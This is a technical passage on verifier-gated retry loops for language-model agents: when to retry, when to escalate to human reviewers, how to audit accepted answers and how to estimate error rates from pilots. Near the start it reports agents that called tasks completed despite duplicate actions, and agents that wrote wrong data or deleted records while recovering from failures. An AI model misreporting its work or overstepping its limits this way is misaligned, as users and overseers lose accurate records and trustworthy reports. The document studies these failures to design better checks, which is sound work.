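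Preventing a duplicate doesn't reveal whether the original action succeeded. In the fault tests of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain when the system had no separate step to reconcile its records with the service's. An idempotency key also doesn't correct an action that was wrong the first time. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) found that agents recovering from a failure sometimes wrote wrong data or deleted records they should have kept, and recommends limiting what a recovering agent may change.

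Duplicates are easy to miss in an error count. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where Li found a duplicate. To catch duplicates, a team has to compare the service's own record of actions with what the user asked for.

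## How sending cases to human reviewers changes the comparison

If the program escalates its unresolved requests to human reviewers, every request gets an answer, and the reviewers' mistakes add to the errors that the verifier let through. If U is the share of requests that are unresolved and h is the reviewer error rate,

errors per request = wrong answers accepted + U × h.

When all tasks are equally hard, this becomes

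(f(1 − p)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^K) + h × (1 − s)^K.

Reviewers see only the requests on which the verifier rejected every attempt. They never see a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, so even a perfect reviewer can't bring the error rate below the first term.

The table applies the formula to the earlier mixture of 80% easy and 20% hard tasks, with h = 5%.

| Policy, per 100 requests | Requests reviewed | Wrong answers released without review | Wrong answers after review | Total errors |
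|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 0 | 23.0 | 0 | 23.0 |
| Unchecked, with a random share reviewed | 24.6 | 17.4 | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| One attempt, then review | 24.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Up to two attempts, then review | 15.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Up to five attempts, then review | 9.3 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Up to ten attempts, then review | 4.3 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| Review everything | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

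Allowing five attempts instead of one cuts the reviewers' work by more than half but more than doubles the errors. The reviewers would have correctly handled most of the requests that no longer reach them.

A fair comparison gives the unchecked answers as much human help as the loop gets. If reviewers handled a random 24.6% of the unchecked answers, the error rate would be 18.6%, still more than five times the rate with one checked attempt. The workload is the same in both cases, but reviewers are more useful when the verifier selects their cases, because about 84% of rejected first attempts are wrong, compared with 23% of a random sample.

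One checked attempt followed by review has fewer errors than reviewing everything. This assumes the same h for every request, but reviewers would probably make fewer mistakes on the easy tasks, which make up most of what the verifier accepts.

### When to retry and when to escalate

For every 100 requests, going from one attempt to five adds 5.3 wrong answers and sends 15.3 fewer cases to reviewers. The extra attempts therefore reduce total errors only if reviewers would have gotten more than about 35% (5.3/15.3) of those cases wrong.

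The same test applies to each attempt separately. An accepted answer replaces a human review, so an attempt lowers the error rate only if the percentage of its accepted answers that are wrong is below the reviewer's error rate, h. In the mixture, that percentage is 3% on the first attempt, 18% on the second, 52% on the third and about two-thirds from then on. Requests should therefore go to a reviewer after one rejection if the reviewer's error rate is 5%, and after two if it is 25%.

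This test ignores costs. Let E be the cost of an error, R the cost of a review and c the cost of an attempt. For attempt j, let e be the wrong share of the answers accepted on it and s the share of the remaining requests that it resolves. Escalating now costs R + hE on average. Trying once more and then escalating if the verifier rejects the answer costs

c + seE + (1 − s)(R + hE).

The retry is cheaper when

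e + c/(sE) < h + R/E.

Suppose attempts cost almost nothing and h is 5%. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the right-hand side is 10%, and the program should escalate after one rejection. If an error costs as much as five reviews, the right-hand side is 25%, and the program should escalate after two rejections. At two reviews, it is 55%, and the program should escalate after three. If an error costs less than about 1.6 reviews, the program should never escalate. As in the loop without review, each rejection weakens the case for another attempt, so looking one attempt ahead is enough.

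The retry test is a version of a rule that Chow derived for classifiers. Under Chow's rule, a classifier refuses a case when the probability that its best available answer is wrong exceeds the cost of refusing divided by the cost of an error. When refusing means sending the case to a fallible person, that ratio is h + R/E. The retry test differs from Chow's rule in that it applies to an answer the next attempt might produce, rather than one the program already has.

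With a single h, the rule treats every case as equally hard for the reviewer. Research on *learning to defer* (e.g. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) compares the model and the person on each kind of case. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of contract questions and the reviewer on 35%, while the model is wrong on 20% of invoice questions and the reviewer on 2%. Sending 100 contract questions to the reviewer removes 5 errors, but sending 100 invoice questions removes 18, even though the model is better at invoices than at contracts. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points to a later version of the method that also limits how many cases each expert receives.

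The verifier's messages can also show when to escalate. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studied agents whose proposed actions had to comply with a policy, and allowed three retries. It concludes that raising the limit to five or ten would have had a negligible effect, because in the runs that got stuck the verifier gave the same reason for every rejection. A program could therefore escalate as soon as a reason repeats.

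### A test on financial questions

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a loop that sends unresolved requests to an expert. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, answered questions about financial reports, and a stronger one, gpt-6-luna, scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback for the next attempt. The table shows the results for 1,476 hard questions.

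| Score needed for release | Retry cap | Sent to expert | Errors per released answer | Wrong answers released, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 68% | 13.5% | 4.3 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 37% | 14.4% | 9.1 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 98% | 6.3% | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 82% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

With the lower threshold, the second attempt released 31 more answers per 100 questions, and about 15% of them were wrong. The second attempt would lower total errors only if the expert got more than 15% of those questions wrong. Cho and Sun define a right answer as one that the expert would approve, so in their framework the expert's error rate, h, is zero. The second attempt can then only add errors, but it nearly halves the expert's workload.

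Retries are much safer with the strict threshold. Of the 238 answers that first got full marks on a later attempt, only two were wrong, so these retries would lower the total number of errors even if the expert failed on only 1% of the questions. These answers were no less reliable than the 32 that got full marks on the first attempt, two of which were wrong, although 32 is too few for a useful comparison. With the threshold of 0.90, later acceptances were less reliable, as usual. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 13.5% were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those accepted later.

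No working experts took part. The labels came from the benchmark's reference answers and the researchers' corrections, so the study can't show how often a real analyst would have answered the escalated questions correctly.

### How often people miss a model's mistakes

The evidence on h is mixed, and some of it suggests a rate far worse than 5%. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care physicians to edit AI-written replies to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians each saw 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

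h differs from the miss rate of about 70% because some of the answers a reviewer sees are right. In the mixture, 20.7 of the 24.6 answers that the verifier rejects on the first attempt are wrong. If reviewers saw each rejected answer, corrected 30% of the wrong ones and left the right ones alone, h would be about 59%. The total error rate would be 16.8% with one attempt and 14.1% with five. Retries would then be better than early escalation, because h would exceed the 35% break-even rate.

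This calculation is probably too pessimistic for escalated requests. The physicians had no warning that a particular draft was faulty, whereas reviewers know that an escalated request has failed a check. Reviewers have also done much better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, cites a finding that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. Correcting a record of what someone said may be easier than noticing bad medical advice, but the review also warns that omissions are hard to spot.

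People can trust a model too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A review screen that allows one-click approval but requires a form for each correction may therefore raise h.

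Too little trust also causes errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The academy sample followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the public sample at 3.9%, but both more often failed to follow right advice. In a retry loop, a reviewer who trusts too little might discard a right answer that the verifier had wrongly rejected. That matters little when most rejected answers are wrong, but more when a strong model is paired with a strict verifier.

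A person working with a model isn't necessarily more accurate than the model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a language model did better than the model alone, although they moved less towards its guess when the guess was wrong. The model was from the GPT-3.5 family, so the result is weak evidence about people working with current models.

### Misses when errors are rare

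People miss something more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested ways to reduce it on a platform where people label medical images. Abnormal cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, but the researchers varied how often they appeared among the practice images with known answers. Participants missed fewer abnormal cells when the practice images were balanced, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no.

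The prevalence effect should be weaker for escalated requests than for accepted answers. A reviewer who sees only rejected first attempts finds about five in six wrong. A reviewer who checks answers accepted on the first attempt finds about one in 33 wrong and may stop expecting errors. A team therefore can't safely use an h measured on one group for the other. Epping and Caplin's result suggests mixing known errors into the accepted answers and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

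Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how expecting few errors affects reviewers, using AI reviewers instead of people. Each reviewer checked a brief containing nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When the prompt put the writer's error rate at a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Lijo's theory predicts the same effect in people, but this experiment can't confirm that.

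### Escalated cases are harder than average

Measuring h by giving reviewers a random sample of requests will usually give a value that is too low, because the loop has already removed most of the easy requests from those that normally reach reviewers.

Suppose reviewers fail on 1% of the easy tasks in the mixture and 21% of the hard ones, so their error rate on a random sample is 5%. But after one attempt, 70% of the escalated requests are hard, and the reviewers' error rate rises to 15%. After five attempts, nearly all are hard, and it rises to 21%.

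| Policy | h on escalated requests | Predicted total errors with h = 5% | Actual total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then review | 15% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Up to two attempts, then review | 20% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| Up to five attempts, then review | 21% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Unchecked, random 24.6% reviewed | 5% | 18.6% | 18.6% |

The gap between one checked attempt and random review narrows but remains large. One attempt also remains better than five, even though the reviewers' error rate of 21% seems high enough to justify some retries. Whether a retry helps depends on the reviewers' error rate on the requests it would resolve, which are easier than the ones left over. These reviewers would fail on only 6% of the requests that a second attempt resolves, while 18% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

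To compare the error rates of reviewers and further retries, the team can use a trial set in which each request goes to a human reviewer after its first rejection, while the loop continues for several more attempts. An independent expert can then judge whether the reviewers' answers or the later attempts were wrong more often.

### Time pressure and the length of the queue

Retries also shorten the review queue, which may give reviewers more time for each case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without time pressure. In about 7% of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Under time pressure, this share was about the same, but the experts' estimates were less accurate. The researchers relied on descriptive statistics because few assessments changed, so they could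 have missed a modest effect of time pressure on the share.

Lijo's model of checking shows how the length of the queue could affect h. If an answer contains an error, the probability that a reviewer hasn't found it after V minutes is

e^(−V/κ),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Suppose κ is five minutes, reviewers correct every error they find, and they divide a fixed amount of time equally among the escalated requests. The mixture then gives these total error rates:

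| Reviewers' time per 100 requests | One attempt | Up to two attempts | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.7% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 4 hours | 5.2% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 hours | 10.1% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

With eight hours, reviewers can spend about 20 minutes on each request that fails its first check, and escalating those requests immediately works best. With two hours, they have less than five minutes for each and miss 38% of the errors. A second attempt then helps because it cuts the queue from 25 requests to 15, which leaves almost eight minutes for each. Errors on hard tasks would probably take longer to find than they do in this model, so a short-staffed team might benefit even more from a second attempt. The model also leaves out fatigue and the delay for users at the back of the queue.

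A fixed h therefore works only if reviewers have enough time at every retry cap the team is considering. Otherwise, the team should measure h for each cap, at the workload that cap would create.

### Judging an answer or solving the request afresh

The program can show the reviewer the rejected answer or only the original request. A proposed answer may save time, especially if it needs only one small correction, but it can also mislead the reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on human reliance and reports that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but reduce undue reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the task. People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it.

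Reviewers can't find some errors by checking the answer alone. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting, where a lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is fabricated but can find an omitted controlling case only by redoing the research. For such tasks, a quick review can have a high h even if the reviewer checks every sentence correctly.

Editing a draft does not always take less time than writing a reply. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices. The AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to the clinicians' work.

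Whether to show the reviewer a rejected answer depends partly on the number of attempts. In the mixture, about 16% of the answers that fail their first check are right, so showing the answer sometimes saves the reviewer from solving the task. After five rejections, the last answer is right in only about 0.3% of cases, so the reviewer loses almost nothing by starting from the request. The program can still pass on the reasons for the rejections, which may reveal an ambiguous question or a missing file.

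If reviewers judge a proposed answer, small checks may be more reliable than one verdict on the whole. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person reviews a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements, checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. When one of 20 requirements fails, a single random check finds the fault 5% of the time, and 20 independent random checks find it 64% of the time. Checking each of the 20 once would always find it if the reviewer made no mistakes.

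Each check a reviewer makes is another chance to reject a correct answer, just as it is when several verifiers must all accept an answer. If a reviewer wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, 20 checks would reject 18% of correct schedules, and human reviewers also get tired. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that a series of small checks can keep both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances within set limits when one large check with the same total effort can't, provided each small check is sufficiently easier. Their simulations used language models as reviewers, so nobody has yet tested the theory in this form with people.

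### Spending a limited review budget

When reviewers can't handle every escalated request, the program has to choose which ones they review. A review is useful only if the reviewer can do something about the error, so the probability of an error is not enough to rank the requests.

In September 2026, Park and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. They used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, inserted errors into half of them, and allowed 144 reviews. One method ranked answers by estimated risk alone. The other multiplied that risk by how easily someone could correct the error and by how serious it was.

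In both queues, almost every reviewed answer was wrong, so each left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. The risk queue included about 43 errors that someone could correct directly from the source data, such as a wrong number, while the other queue included about 102. After those corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained with the risk queue and 72% with the other.

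The second queue found errors that were easier to correct but not more serious. Park and colleagues found that, weighted by severity, it left 67% of the errors unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk queue. It also included none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. The researchers set the values for severity and ease of correction by hand, and the second queue's advantage disappeared when they raised the components of ease of correction by 0.2. No people reviewed the answers. The main measure also doesn't count recognising a wrong answer that can't be corrected, although a real reviewer could stop that answer from reaching the user.

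In a retry loop, the gain from reviewing a request is the amount that review lowers its probability of error, multiplied by the harm an error would cause. The program should first send reviewers the requests with the largest gain per minute of review. A request that reviewers are unlikely to resolve may come last even if the model's answer is almost certainly wrong, and the program can report it as unresolved instead.

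### When reviewers check what the verifier accepts

In some settings nobody would release a model's answer without review. The program then discards rejected answers and sends accepted ones to an expert, the reverse of escalation. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied this arrangement for mathematical proofs in October 2026. The average number of reviews for each right answer found is

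1 + f(1 − p)/(tp).

The 1 is the review of the right answer, and the rest is time spent reviewing wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Nie and colleagues require t to stay above a chosen level, because discarding a proof may mean losing a discovery, and then try to make f as small as possible.

The paper's method, OSVerify, splits the verifier's work between two models. One searches the whole proof and its parts for possible errors, and the other judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. On a set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with t (the share of right proofs accepted) at 95% or more, ordinary voting by model judges accepted 62% of wrong proofs. OSVerify accepted 30%, and a version with additional training accepted 10%. If one proof in ten were right and t were 95%, an expert would have to read about 6.8 accepted proofs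 to find a right one with ordinary voting, 3.8 with OSVerify and 2.0 with the version given additional training.

Across all the benchmarks, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong proofs that needed review by 46% on average, or 57% with training. On research-level problems, the reduction without training was 34%. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used to report the results, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. They also counted wrong proofs rather than hours of review, and the errors that a good automatic check misses may be the subtle ones that take an expert longest to find.

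### Auditing accepted answers

Reviewers can find falsely accepted answers only if the program sends them some accepted answers as well. Suppose auditors correct a share d of the wrong answers they see and spoil a share g of the right ones. If a share e of the answers are wrong, each audit removes on average

e × d − (1 − e) × g

errors. With d = 70% and g = 0.5%, auditing 100 answers from the mixture that passed on the first attempt removes about 1.6 errors. Auditing 100 that passed on the third attempt removes about 36. A program that records the attempt number can therefore direct audits to the answers most likely to be wrong.

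Reviewing every answer accepted on the third attempt or later would have the same effect as stopping after two attempts and escalating the rest. Both policies send reviewers 15.4 of every 100 requests, and both have an error rate of 4.7% when h = 5%. The additional attempts are worthwhile only if the accepted answers help reviewers work faster or more accurately.

Whether to audit first-attempt acceptances depends on the consequences of an error. In an example of Lijo's, finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85% of the answers are wrong. In the mixture, 3% of first-attempt acceptances are wrong, which justifies about six minutes of checking each, compared with about 20 minutes for answers accepted on the third attempt.

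Lijo also calculates how large an audit would have to be to show that checking is unnecessary. A team would have to audit 352 random answers without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. This assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 30%, as the physicians did, the same result shows only that the error rate is below about 2.8%.

Cho and Sun's experiment gives an idea of how much expert work it takes to show that a loop is safe before using it. They required 90% confidence that no more than 5% of released answers would be wrong. With 1,000 expert evaluations, their method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it chose the strict threshold and a cap of ten attempts in 29 trials. That rule released answers to 25% of new questions, and 1.2% of those answers were wrong. If evaluating an answer takes as long as handling a request,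 the loop has to process 20,000 requests before it saves the experts any time overall.

Audits also protect against a verifier that is worse than expected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food assistance programme. Under one policy, staff reviewed only the cases that an AI system flagged. Another added ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the system flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target with review of flagged cases alone and 27 with both kinds of review. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The drop was smaller under the combined policy because staff could still find errors that the system had missed. These detection rates were assumed, not measured on a working system.

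Portugal has used a similar division of work for about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each claim with its invoices and other documents. It marks mismatches for a manual check and matches as "No Verification Needed". In a test on 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the individual checks. Once the system was in use, their productivity rose by about 20%.

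Mistaken matches were rare in the test, but a reviewer who follows the labels won't see them in daily use. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which suggests that fewer people received decisions they thought unfair. But appeals are unlikely to reveal false acceptances, because an applicant who receives too much money has little reason to complain. A random audit of items marked as matches would find some of these errors.

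## Estimating the error rate from labelled samples and simulation

A team can estimate a loop's error rate by running a pilot. The team takes a random sample of real requests, has the model attempt each one several times (Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64 attempts per task), and records the verifier's verdict on every attempt. Someone then labels each attempt right or wrong. The pilot should use the same model, prompt and temperature as the planned loop. It should also keep generating attempts after the verifier accepts one, because the extra attempts show what could have happened on another run.

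### Labels from a stronger standard than the verifier

The labels have to come from a more accurate source than the verifier, such as a larger test suite, a set of reference answers or an expert. If the verifier supplies the labels too, every accepted answer counts as right, so the estimate of f is zero whatever its true value.

The mistake of grading answers with the verifier can be hard to notice. If the verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones also did the grading, the strong model would appear to have a success rate of 78%, close to its true rate of 80%. The weak model (p = 20%), with up to ten attempts, would appear to answer 96% of requests correctly and none incorrectly. In fact, 67% of its requests would end in a right answer and 28% in a wrong one. Stroebl and colleagues note that the differences they found between weak and strong models would also have been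 invisible if HumanEval's original tests had served as both verifier and benchmark.

Labellers shouldn't see the verifier's verdicts, because knowing that an answer passed may make them less critical. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, final grading began only after both models had finished, so the grades could not influence the retries.

A loop that withholds unresolved requests never releases a rejected attempt, so the team doesn't need to label those attempts. The formula for errors per request includes f(1 − p), the share of all attempts that are wrong and accepted, which Liu and colleagues treat as a single quantity. The team can estimate that share from labels on the accepted answers, and s from the verdicts. For the weak model, this means 73 fewer labels per 100 attempts. The team still needs labels on rejected attempts if it wants to estimate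 p, t and f separately, or if the loop will release its last attempt even when it is rejected.

Labelling mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Out of 100 attempts by the strong model, the verifier accepts 76 right answers and 2 wrong ones. If labellers mark 1% of right answers as wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted answers rises from 2.6% to 3.5%. Rechecking the accepted answers marked wrong, only about three per 100 attempts, would remove most of this increase. Wrong answers that labellers mark as right are harder to correct, because collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal them.

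### Simulating the loop

With estimates of p, t and f for each task, a short program can simulate the whole policy:

1. Pick a task at random and look up its rates.
2. Generate an attempt that is right with probability p. Accept it with probability t if it is right and f if it is wrong.
3. If the attempt passes, release it. If it fails, go back to step 2 until there have been K attempts.
4. If all K attempts fail, apply the chosen rule, which may be to withhold the answer, release the last attempt or send the request to a reviewer who is wrong with probability h.
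5. Record whether the request ended in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and count the attempts and reviews.

After 10,000 runs, the number of wrong answers divided by 10,000 gives errors per request. Dividing the same number of wrong answers by the number of answers released gives errors per released answer.

### Replaying stored attempts

Replay uses the stored attempts instead of estimated rates. The program shuffles a task's attempts, goes through them until it reaches an accepted one or the cap, and looks up the label. Stroebl and colleagues did this with 200 programs per task and 1,000 shuffles. Replay doesn't require assuming how often the verifier errs on each task, because it uses the verifier's actual verdict on each stored answer.

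For a simple loop, there is no need to shuffle at all. Suppose a task has n stored attempts, of which the verifier accepted A, and B of those are wrong. Averaged over every possible order, the chance of releasing a wrong answer within K attempts is

(B/A) × (1 − C(n − A, K)/C(n, K)),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The fraction C(n − A, K)/C(n, K) is the chance that all K attempts are rejected ones. If the verifier accepted 3 of 10 attempts and 1 of the 3 is wrong, a cap of three leaves the request unresolved 29.2% of the time, releases a wrong answer 23.6% of the time and a right one 47.2% of the time. Averaging these results over the tasks gives an unbiased estimate for any cap up to n.

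Replay can't go beyond n attempts without reusing answers. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) draws with replacement from 100 stored answers per question. There is a 92% chance that 256 draws will include the highest-scoring stored answer to a question at least once, so the results reflect the stored answers more than the model that wrote them. A simulation based on fitted rates can cover more attempts, but its accuracy depends on the fit, and a pilot with few attempts gives little evidence of how the loop performs with many.

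Shuffling also fails when retries are repairs, because each repair depends on the answer before it. The team then has to store whole sequences of attempts in order. A sequence of five still shows the outcome for every cap from one to five attempts, provided the model isn't given the cap.

### When a formula is enough

A formula is enough if each task keeps the same p, t and f across attempts, even when the tasks differ from each other. The team applies the formula to each task and averages the results. Liu and colleagues' version requires the same way of generating and checking answers on every attempt, whatever the cap. A designer who raises the cap and also adds votes to each check has changed the verifier and needs new rates.

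If every answer must pass several checks, the acceptance rates of individual answers matter too, because some wrong answers pass every check. Han treats the false-accept rate as a property of each case rather than a constant of the verifier. Zhao and colleagues account for this by raising each answer's acceptance probability to the power of the number of checks before averaging.

Simulation is more useful when one request affects another or the rates change during the process. For example, many tasks may share a budget, reviewers may make more mistakes as their queue grows, or repairs may succeed less often each round.

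### The cost of averaging over tasks

The average success rate was misleading for the earlier mixture of 80% easy and 20% hard tasks. The table compares the results of using the 77% mean for every task with those of treating easy and hard tasks separately.

| Retry cap | Wrong answers per 100 requests, using the mean | Wrong answers, kinds separate | Unresolved per 100 requests, using the mean | Unresolved, kinds separate |
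|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 10.9 | under 0.1 | 4.3 |

With a cap of five, the true error rate is 2.5 times the predicted rate. Two attempts per task are enough to detect the problem. If every task had a success rate of 77%, both attempts would be right on 59% of tasks and both wrong on 5%. In the mixture, both are right on 72% of tasks and both wrong on 18%.

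Averaging the verifier's rates causes a similar error. Iyengar used pilots to predict how many more right answers a system would submit on GPQA if it took a majority of nine judge calls instead of relying on one. With 16 attempts per question, the actual gain was 3.3 points. A forecast from average judge rates predicted 7.3 points, while one that kept each task's answers and verdicts together predicted 3.3.

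Taking each task's raw results at face value goes wrong in the other direction. A task with a success rate of 5% has a 66% chance of failing eight times out of eight, which would make it look impossible. Iyengar's remedy is empirical Bayes, which first estimates how difficulty varies across all the tasks and then combines that with each task's own results. If a beta distribution with parameters α and β describes the spread of success rates, a task with k right answers in n attempts gets the estimate

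(α + k)/(α + β + n).

With α = β = 0.5, which describes a set of mostly very easy and very hard tasks, no successes in eight attempts gives an estimated success rate of 5.6% instead of zero. The simulation should draw p from the full range of likely values for the task, since using only the best estimate would repeat the averaging error on a smaller scale.

### Uncertainty that more runs can't remove

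A simulated error rate of 2.5% from 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, and a million runs would reduce that to 0.016. The standard error measures only the noise in the simulation. The input rates may be much less certain, and extra runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

The false-accept rate, f, is usually the least certain input, because a good verifier makes few false acceptances to count. If the verifier accepted none of 100 wrong answers, f could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, because a higher f would give that result less than 5% of the time. A simulation that set f to the observed rate of 0 would produce no errors, however many times it ran. The next table shows the error rates that follow from the limits on f, treating p and t as known.

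| False acceptances among 100 wrong answers | 95% limits on f | Errors per released answer, strong model | Errors per released answer, weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 3.0% | up to 0.8% | up to 11% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 1.3% to 4.4% | 17% to 43% |

The same evidence about the verifier may be good enough for the strong model but nearly useless for the weak one. To show that fewer than 1% of released answers are wrong, the team would need to find that the verifier accepts none of 77 wrong answers from the strong model, which takes about 385 attempts to collect. For the weak model, the team would need the same result on about 1,250 wrong answers, which takes about 1,560 attempts.

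These limits assume that the wrong answers are independent. If the 100 wrong answers came from only 10 tasks, and the verifier either caught every mistake on a task or missed every one, the pilot would have tested only 10 independent cases. The upper limit on f would then rise from 3% to 26%, and the strong model's limit on errors per released answer would rise from 0.8% to 6.4%. More tasks with fewer attempts each would give a better estimate of f.

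The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of the data. Resampling whole tasks, with all their attempts, keeps related mistakes together. But if the pilot contains no false acceptances, no resample will contain any, and the bootstrap will estimate an error rate of exactly zero. The upper limit above is the one to use in that case.

The wrong answers also have to resemble the ones the model will produce in use. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the checks in their catalogue of agent loops on finished work that they had deliberately damaged. They labelled each example when they chose the damage, before any check ran. After they repaired the checks, none of 209 damaged examples passed, which put the upper limit on f at 1.8%. The same checks then accepted 23.3% of examples with a new kind of damage. The original examples had guided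 the repairs, so rejecting them was no longer much evidence that the checks would catch other defects.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn against testing a check only with mistakes its author thought of. One of their checks, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations to a list of known law reports, the series that publish court decisions. It therefore never examined a made-up case from a series missing from the list. An author working from the same list could easily have written only test cases that the search would find. Real wrong answers from the pilot are safer test material, if there are enough of them.

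### How well forecasts from pilots have done

Iyengar built a planning method, SPLIT, that uses a pilot to decide which models to use, how many attempts to make and how much to check them. It predicts the share of right answers each option would give within a budget and picks the option with the highest share. Iyengar fitted the method on half of the tasks, usually with 32 attempts at each, and scored its choice on the other half. In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. For example, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because one attempt by that model cost more than the smallest budgets allowed, so the system submitted no answers at those budgets.

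A method can choose well among options even when its forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the method's choices were only 0.54 points worse than the best. Most of the error was common to all the options, so it hardly affected their ranking. That doesn't help a team that needs to know the error rate itself. SPLIT's standard objective also scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so a team that wants to avoid wrong answers would have to add a penalty for them.

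Iyengar also tested how well the method forecasts results, mostly for far more attempts than the pilot contained. One alternative was to fit a power law, a smooth curve, to the pilot's results and extend it. Another was to treat each task's raw rates as its true rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| What the forecast predicted | SPLIT | Power law | Raw task rates |
|---|---|---|---|
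| Right answers with a simulated verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 1.9 | 7.6 | not reported |
| Right answers with public tests, CodeContests | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Right answers with the original tests, HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Right answers with a score threshold, SWE-bench | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Right answers when picking the highest score, SWE-bench | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| At least one right attempt, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 | not reported |
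| At least one right attempt, pool of 175 coding systems | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

SPLIT was more accurate wherever a verifier accepted or rejected answers, as in a retry loop. False acceptances limit how many right answers such a system can return, but a power law fitted to a small pilot keeps predicting growth. With real tests, SPLIT's advantage was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Curve fitting did better when the system picked the highest-scoring answer. That result depends on the very top of the score range, where a pilot has little data. Iyengar found that assuming a bell curve there, instead of using the measured scores, turned an overestimate of about 5 points into an underestimate of about 7. Curve fitting was also slightly better at predicting whether any attempt would be right, but the difference for the 175 systems could be due to chance.

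All of these forecasts concern right answers. Iyengar didn't test how well a pilot predicts the number of wrong answers released, so the accuracy in the table may not carry over. A team that plans to cap attempts at three or five can avoid much of the problem by storing at least that many per task and replaying them, which requires no extrapolation.

### Certifying a curve instead of a point

Teams often plot accuracy against the number of attempts and choose the number that looks best. An ordinary 95% confidence interval at that point is misleading because the team picked it after seeing the whole curve, and the highest point may be partly luck. Sarkar and Baichoo studied how many answers it takes to draw a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence.

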